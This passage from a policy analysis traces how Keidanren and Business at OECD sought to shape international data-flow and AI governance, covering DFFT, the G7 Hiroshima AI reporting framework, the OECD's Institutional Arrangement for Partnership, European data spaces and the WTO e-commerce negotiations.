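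The OECD adopted revised Principles seven weeks later, at a ministerial meeting that Japan chaired. Business at OECD wrote in *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the revision reinforced commitments to transparency, information integrity and responsible business conduct. The commitment to transparency fits Keidanren's request fairly well, because the Hiroshima principles call for developers to identify risks and share information about them.

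The other two are harder to connect to a worry about excessive suppression, since they add responsibilities for those who build and use AI. The OECD guidelines for multinationals, whose first draft Keidanren had thought unrealistic, also cover responsible business conduct. In 2026 the OECD built on that approach with guidance on AI risks for companies. An Australian government page, AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, presents it as helping firms that operate under different national laws. The guidance therefore supports interoperability but also gives companies more to check.

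One piece of testimony links Keidanren to the revision. In *Business at OECD (BIAC) Priorities and Engagement*, Johnston (2024), the chairman of Business at OECD, wrote that its policy groups had been "actively contributing" to the revised AI Principles, and he thanked Keidanren for providing Japanese business input. But the article appeared in Keidanren's own magazine, his thanks covered more than 60 years of membership, and he didn't mention any change to the Principles that Keidanren had suggested.

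Keidanren's request also matched what the Japanese government was already doing. In the Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the OECD in May that its work on AI would build on the Hiroshima outcomes. He had just announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to bring in more countries. Keidanren was more likely supporting a plan than starting one, because seven weeks is very little time for a new idea to pass through OECD committees.

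### Who reports under the Hiroshima framework

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the voluntary Hiroshima code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In the resulting questionnaire, launched in February 2025, companies describe how they identify and manage AI risks. The OECD publishes the answers under each company's name.

NTT, the telecommunications group, joined the OECD-led task force that designed it, according to a University of Tokyo handbook (2026). NTT took part as a company, although one of its executives co-chairs Keidanren's digital committee.

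Business at OECD published its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* on 14 April 2025, a day before the deadline for the first reports. The statement called the framework "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. It stressed that reporting was voluntary and at each organisation's discretion, and it supported regulatory interoperability for firms working in several countries. Keidanren would agree with all of this, and most of the other member federations probably would too.

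Japanese companies adopted the framework quickly. Seven of the first 19 organisations listed in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Hitachi and ABEJA followed in November, so by the end of 2025 Japan had nine of the 25 reports, more than any other country.

The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. The OECD (2026) said that this version was meant to be easier for small firms and that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. By 30 November it had published 35 reports for 2026, ten of them French and eight Japanese. Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten had reported again, and Cognisant and Ubie had reported for the first time. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not yet reported again. France's rise in the year of its presidency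 suggests that encouragement from the host government matters a good deal, and such encouragement may also explain part of Japan's early lead.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Supporters see voluntary reporting as a way to establish common practices without waiting for countries to agree on shared laws. The OECD's Jerry Sheehan said in Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) that common reference points can spread good practice and "reduce regulatory fragmentation". Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, offer some independent support for this view. They judged the framework a significant advance and found that preparing the reports had value for companies internally and externally.

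The main criticism is of the reports' content. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, cites reviewers who found the first round high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. The second version is better, with structured questions, separate ones for developers and for companies that only deploy AI, and explicit questions about AI agents and systemic risks. But the study finds that a company could still describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces or any measure it takes against one. The OECD does not verify submissions, and taking part does not certify that a company follows the Hiroshima code.

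This criticism matters even to someone who shares Keidanren's aims. Interoperability saves a company work only if an official in one country can rely on what it has already done for another. If two reports can't be compared, and nobody has checked either, a careful regulator will ask the company to start again. *Unmitigated?* makes the modest proposal that reporting frameworks should require companies to link each mitigation to a risk. Catalogues of suitable measures already exist. Business could accept this requirement without giving up the voluntary principle, though firms would have to admit more in public.

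Business at OECD does not reject binding rules outright. In its 2026 paper it asked for AI regulation that is risk-based, proportionate and "enforceable", builds on existing law, and avoids a "race to the bottom". It also opposed data localisation and rules forcing companies to disclose source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In 2023, Keidanren had similarly asked Japan to resist foreign governments' demands for companies' algorithms and models.

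Keidanren appears in the 2026 paper only in the list of national members. The published PDF has a bookmark left over from drafting that begins "Disney comment-(Clean) REV7_Draft", so Disney apparently commented on the seventh draft. Keidanren may have commented too, but the PDF has no sign of it.

Keidanren seems to have published little under its own name on international AI rules since March 2024. By June 2026, its English-language list for the year, *Policy Proposals* (2026), had two entries, one on relations with the United States and one on the North American trade agreement. Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) presents AI as a field for domestic investment.

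Individual companies are more visible. In *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), Japan's communications ministry (総務省) lists Fujitsu, KDDI, NTT and Rakuten among those sharing information on AI governance through the Friends Group. The plan also includes a study of how the Hiroshima reporting framework fits with national rules, which is close to what Keidanren has requested since 2023. It names the ministry, Singapore's media regulator and a Korean preparatory school as the study's participants.

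## 2020 to 2026: from the DFFT concept to working arrangements

After the Osaka summit Japan had a name for its data policy and a group of governments willing to discuss it, but almost no rules. Keidanren proposed some in July 2020. In Keidanren's *Realizing Free, Open Trade and Investment under COVID-19*, it listed five provisions for the WTO agreement on electronic commerce, which was still under negotiation:

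1. free cross-border data flow
2. a ban on data localisation requirements
3. a ban on making companies disclose source code
4. non-discriminatory treatment of digital products
5. a permanent moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions

Much of this had already come up at the B20 Tokyo Summit. Keidanren doubted that all 164 WTO members would agree, so it wanted interested members to make rules first and bring in others gradually. India and South Africa had refused to endorse this method at Osaka.

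For personal data, Keidanren wanted governments to add bilateral and regional arrangements, such as mutual recognition of "adequacy". This means each side accepts that the other's law protects personal data well enough for companies to transfer it without extra safeguards. Keidanren also wanted international standards that would let organisations share personal data with third parties without the person's consent when this was "particularly necessary for public-interest purposes". Its outline did not specify who would decide what counts as the public interest.

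Six months later Keidanren commented on the EU's Data Governance Act, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2020. The bill set conditions for re-using certain protected data held by public bodies. Keidanren's *Comments on the European Commission's "Data Governance Act"* (2021) supported the aim but asked for clearer duties for companies outside the EU that receive such data. It also warned that strict conditions on "highly sensitive" data must not amount to a ban on transfers. For example, a Japanese drug company that wanted to analyse European hospital data in Osaka would need to know what it had to promise. If the duties were vague, its lawyers might advise it to leave the data in Europe, which would have much the same effect as a localisation law.

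In the same comments, Keidanren asked for the early creation of a Japan–EU data transfer system. Fujii and Muromachi report that new provisions on data flows in the Japan–EU trade agreement came into force on 1 July 2024. The provisions came three and a half years after Keidanren's request, and both governments had their own reasons to want them.

### Rules for governments that want companies' data

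Keidanren published its fullest statement on DFFT, *DFFT推進に向けたデータ流通政策* (on data policy for promoting DFFT), in November 2021. The paper deals at length with data that companies hand to governments. A Japanese government working group had already set out what an agency and a company should agree on before a handover, and officials were considering a model contract. Keidanren wanted the contract to reflect companies' views. It also wanted better data management inside government and safeguards so that officials could not force companies to provide data.

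A mobile phone operator might be willing to give a city its records of crowd movements after an earthquake. It would want to know who will see them, how the city will store them and whether the police can obtain them later. Without those assurances, it may refuse, or agree only because it is afraid to refuse.

Keidanren wanted these domestic rules to match international ones on *government access*, the power of police, security services and other authorities to obtain data that companies hold. It saw this issue as closely linked to localisation, since a country that fears access by foreign governments has a reason to keep data at home. An OECD committee had warned in December 2020 that the lack of common principles could lead to undue restrictions on data flows. Keidanren wanted Japan to lead the work on such principles and to include non-personal data, such as factory readings, in that work.

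The OECD adopted a declaration on the subject in December 2022. It has seven principles and is non-binding, according to Fujii and Muromachi. It covers only personal data, so it met just part of Keidanren's request.

Keidanren also admitted in 2021 that there was no shared understanding of what "trust" meant in DFFT. Japan's own data strategy had treated trust as a matter of who sent a piece of data, what it states and when, which is closer to authenticity than to privacy. For example, an electronic signature can show that a hospital sent a patient's record, but not that the patient agreed to its being shared. Keidanren wanted Japan to reconsider which elements of trust DFFT needed and then lead the international discussion.

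### The B7 Tokyo Summit and the move to the OECD

DFFT had lost momentum abroad by then. In *Initiatives of METI's International Office to Accelerate the Implementation of DFFT Concept* (2022), Mizushima of BIAC Japan interviewed Maiko Meguro, the official in charge of DFFT at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Mizushima recalled that Europe had equated "trust" with its own data protection regulation, China had associated DFFT with government control of data, and the United States had feared that promoting DFFT would speed up China's data localisation. Meguro was more positive and said she knew of no conflict over the concept itself.

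Meguro thought the important change came in 2022, when Germany chaired the G7. Until then DFFT had mainly been a subject for trade talks. That year the G7's digital ministers adopted an action plan for it, which allowed for practical measures alongside trade rules. METI's study group had concluded that bridging the gap between two countries' laws was more realistic than concentrating on the law of the country receiving the data. Meguro described a plan to test this idea in a joint study with the OECD and then have the G7 decide on a new system "around May 2023".

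Keidanren and seven other federations met for the B7 Tokyo Summit on 19 and 20 April 2023. Prime Minister Kishida and three ministers attended as guests, according to Keidanren (2023). Kishida received the recommendations on the second day and said he would like to use them for the Hiroshima summit (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Handing Over of the B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations*, 2023).

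In its joint recommendation, the B7 (2023) proposed a "Free and Fair Trade and Investment Club", with the G7 and the EU at its core. Other countries could join if they met certain criteria within a set time, and members would open their markets further to one another. One criterion was a commitment to DFFT, which the B7 defined through four disciplines. These four match the first four items on Keidanren's 2020 list, in the same order and nearly the same words, though the B7 added "algorithms" to the item on source code.

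This is good evidence that Keidanren, as host, got its own position into a text signed by the main American and European federations. But all four ideas were common in trade policy by then, so the other federations may have suggested them too.

The B7 also wanted government access to data to be necessary, proportionate and open to legal challenge. On AI, it asked governments to prioritize interoperability in their national policies, so that they would not later need a complicated set of bilateral agreements like those on data. In a request that seems less in keeping with free flow, the B7 argued that companies should be paid for granting access to data they hold, because data "are created based on costly innovation".

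Finally, the B7 supported "an institutional arrangement for partnership among government, private sector, and academia". Ten days later the G7's digital ministers endorsed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), and the leaders followed in May. Although the wording is almost identical, the influence probably ran from government to business, since Meguro had described the plan ten months before the B7 met. The World Economic Forum had also had a task force on DFFT since 2022, and its *From Fragmentation to Coordination* (2023) called for work on such a mechanism too.

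The G7 ministers were much less strict than the B7 about what DFFT required. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they agreed that countries could build trust through "various legal and voluntary frameworks, guidelines, standards, technologies and other means", a position that a government could support without lifting a data localisation law.

### What the new body does

The OECD approved the IAP in December 2023. Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister, had wanted a permanent structure because data policy kept moving between temporary forums. He also wanted technical experts to join officials and regulators in the discussions.

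The Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* describes a design in which an existing OECD committee, made up of governments, makes the decisions. Working groups of officials, experts and outside stakeholders take on particular projects and advise the committee. A secretariat at the OECD supports them.

At a March 2024 meeting recorded in the Digital Agency's *International Data Governance Advisory Committee (1st)* (2024), private-sector members told Kono that firms often go beyond what foreign law requires when they transfer data, because they want to reduce their risk. Such a body might help by providing a clear overview of how each country applies its rules. This would cut the cost of legal research and spare firms some unnecessary precautions without requiring any country to change its law.

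In its anniversary paper on the OECD that same month, Keidanren welcomed the IAP and said it expected working groups, with business taking part, to develop "concrete rules" by looking for ways to remove bottlenecks. Business participation was easy to grant, since the G7 had promised stakeholders a role from the start. The request for rules was harder to meet because the working groups can only advise, and members of the OECD committee would have to agree on anything that limited their own laws.

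The results so far look modest. The OECD has set up a DFFT Expert Community, where stakeholders can "inform the development of concrete responses to practical challenges", according to the OECD's *Cross-border data flows*. In August 2026 the OECD's page on DFFT described the community's purpose but named no completed project. The OECD has also published research on data flows, before and after it approved the IAP. Its *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* (2022) compared countries' approaches and found enough common ground to support future interoperability. A policy brief by the Global Solutions Initiative (2026) draws on a 2025 OECD and WTO study of open data flow regimes.

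Japan created a domestic study group to pass companies' requests to the IAP. It met five times between January 2024 and January 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *International Data Governance Study Group*. The group gives Japanese firms a route to the OECD through their own government, separate from the one through Keidanren and Business at OECD.

### A Japanese supplier and a European data space

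While the OECD was setting up its new body, European industry was building *data spaces*, which could affect Japanese firms sooner. A data space, such as Catena-X for the car industry, is a shared system through which companies exchange data under agreed rules. The company that provides the data decides who may use it and for what. An underlying *trust framework* confirms that the companies are who they claim to be and that nobody has altered the data.

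Keidanren's *Towards the Construction of Industrial Data Spaces* (October 2024) presents data spaces as an opportunity and a threat. The EU increasingly requires information about products, through a carbon charge on certain imports and "digital product passports". Keidanren saw a risk that using a data space would become mandatory in international business.

Suppose a German carmaker asks a Japanese maker of battery parts for the carbon footprint of each batch and accepts the answer only through a European data space. The supplier would have to do roughly the following:

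1. Prove its identity and obtain a digital certificate that the data space accepts.
2. Calculate the footprint by the required method and put the result into the required format.
3. Set the terms of use, for example that the carmaker may use the figures for regulatory reporting but may not pass them to a rival supplier.
4. Send the data in a form that lets the carmaker check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it.

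Japan had no public trust framework in 2024, and Keidanren wrote that Japanese companies were "forced to rely on the trust framework of overseas data spaces". The supplier would therefore first have to register under a system that European governments and companies control, and might have to register again if an important customer elsewhere used a different one. A large manufacturer could probably cope with this, but a firm with thirty employees might lose the order.

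Keidanren therefore wanted Japan's Digital Agency to build a Japanese trust framework and negotiate mutual recognition with other countries. The supplier could then prove its identity once, at home, and the German carmaker would accept the Japanese certificate. Keidanren had used "interoperability" in this sense since 2018.

Even with mutual recognition of identities, the supplier would still have to do the second step twice if Europe and Asia calculate carbon footprints differently. Keidanren therefore asked for common calculation and reporting rules, starting with countries in the Asia Zero Emission Community, a group promoted by Japan.

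The EU would also have to agree, and it has no clear reason to hurry. Japan had no industrial data space that worked with the European ones, so it had little to offer in return. One participant in the March 2024 meeting with Kono thought Japan would struggle to counter European rules alone and should develop a system with other Asian countries first. Keidanren's plan to involve South-East Asia is based on similar reasoning. Keidanren had worried about Japan's weak position since at least 2021, when it warned that Japan might have to accept rules and tools from Gaia-X, the European project behind several data spaces, without a say in them.

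In its earlier trade papers, Keidanren mostly asked governments to remove obstacles, but in the 2024 proposal it wanted the state to build data spaces and pay for much of the work. It called data spaces a "quasi-public good" and proposed that the government increase its budget for developing and launching them. Industry would pay an appropriate share of the running costs, with public support for small firms. The argument for public funding is reasonable, since a trust framework is worth little until many companies use it and no single firm would pay for it. But large exporters would be among the main beneficiaries, while taxpayers would carry the early risk.

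Keidanren promised to set up a public-private council to carry out the plan. Undated slides on Speaker Deck list Keidanren in a Japan Digital Ecosystem Partnership with the Digital Agency, METI and several industry groups, which may have resulted from that promise. The wider legal framework was still unfinished in mid-2025, when the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments June 25* called a comprehensive framework for using data a continuing challenge for Japan.

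### Setbacks at the WTO

The B7 had hoped for a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, containing the same four disciplines, before the organisation's ministerial conference in February 2024. The American government ended that hope in October 2023, when it withdrew its support for rules on free data flows, localisation and source code, saying it needed room to settle its own policy on technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce had signed the B7 text six months earlier.

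Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the negotiations, published a text in July 2024 without those rules. Countries that join do commit not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The text therefore includes the fifth item on Keidanren's 2020 list, but not the three that would have done most for cross-border data.

The WTO-wide moratorium remained temporary. In November 2023, Business at OECD's *Trading Better, Living Better* had asked the OECD to help make it permanent. At the conference, ministers extended it only until their next meeting or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Two weeks later, in its anniversary paper, Keidanren again called for it to be made permanent, citing an OECD estimate that governments lose little revenue by not charging these duties.

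That estimate is a fair answer to part of the Indian and South African objection, but it doesn't address the worry about permanently giving up the option to impose such duties.

### Does it matter that DFFT is so loose?

By 2023 even supporters of DFFT were impatient. In April the Tech7, a group of technology industry associations from the G7, wrote that DFFT was widely understood but had "still few concrete results". In October a researcher at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto asked for a clearer distinction between DFFT and open data, according to Digital Watch's *Opportunities of Cross-Border Data Flow-DFFT for Development* (2023), an automatically generated summary. Keidanren had made a similar complaint about "trust" two years earlier.

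Meguro defended the open definition in her interview with Mizushima. She argued that the meaning of trust would change as technology produced new regulations, so a fixed list of categories would become outdated. She acknowledged that each country had its own idea of DFFT, but argued that in practice officials could find ways to move data between different legal systems without first settling which system was right.

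*How G7 Can Use Data Free Flow With Trust to Build Global Data Governance* (2023), published by the American technology think tank ITIF, supports a similar approach. It favours flexible cooperation among a small group of ambitious countries that others could join later, and cites digital trade agreements among countries such as Singapore, Chile and New Zealand as evidence that this works.

Events in late 2023 partly support this defence. The United States abandoned the strict version of free data flow at the WTO in October, yet the OECD, which includes the United States and normally decides by consensus, approved the IAP in December. A DFFT that required a ban on localisation might well have lost American support. But the episode also shows that DFFT commits its members to little, since Washington could stay in the process while opposing the rules that Keidanren and the B7 thought DFFT should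 contain.

The other criticism is that the benefits of free data flows may be shared unequally. At the Kyoto forum, UN official Junhua Li worried that developing countries might become suppliers of data without receiving adequate benefits, according to the automatic summary in Digital Watch's *High Level Leaders Session I* (2023). A company with large data centres and skilled analysts can benefit more from free data flows than a small firm in a country with neither. In 2026 the Global Solutions Initiative argued that DFFT's long-term success depends on closing the digital divide between rich and developing economies, and that trust should include digital inclusion.

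A precise definition could make this imbalance worse, and a loose one doesn't cause it. The B7's four disciplines were clear, and they would have limited what poorer countries could do to keep data at home. The B7's idea of paying data holders, "especially industry", would also favour those that already have the data. But the B7 also wanted the G7 to help developing countries with digital technology and personal data protection laws. Such laws would give citizens some protection, but they would not supply the computing power or skills that local firms need to compete.

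Putting the IAP in the OECD makes the criticism harder to answer, because India and South Africa, which stayed out of the Osaka Track, are not OECD members and have no vote there. A private-sector member raised a similar concern at the March 2024 meeting with Kono, arguing that the G7 should not discuss data governance alone and that many countries, including those of the G20, should take part. Keidanren's own answer that month was to encourage others to adopt OECD rules. It promised to explain the rules' benefits to business groups in countries that wanted to join the OECD, such as Indonesia and Thailand.
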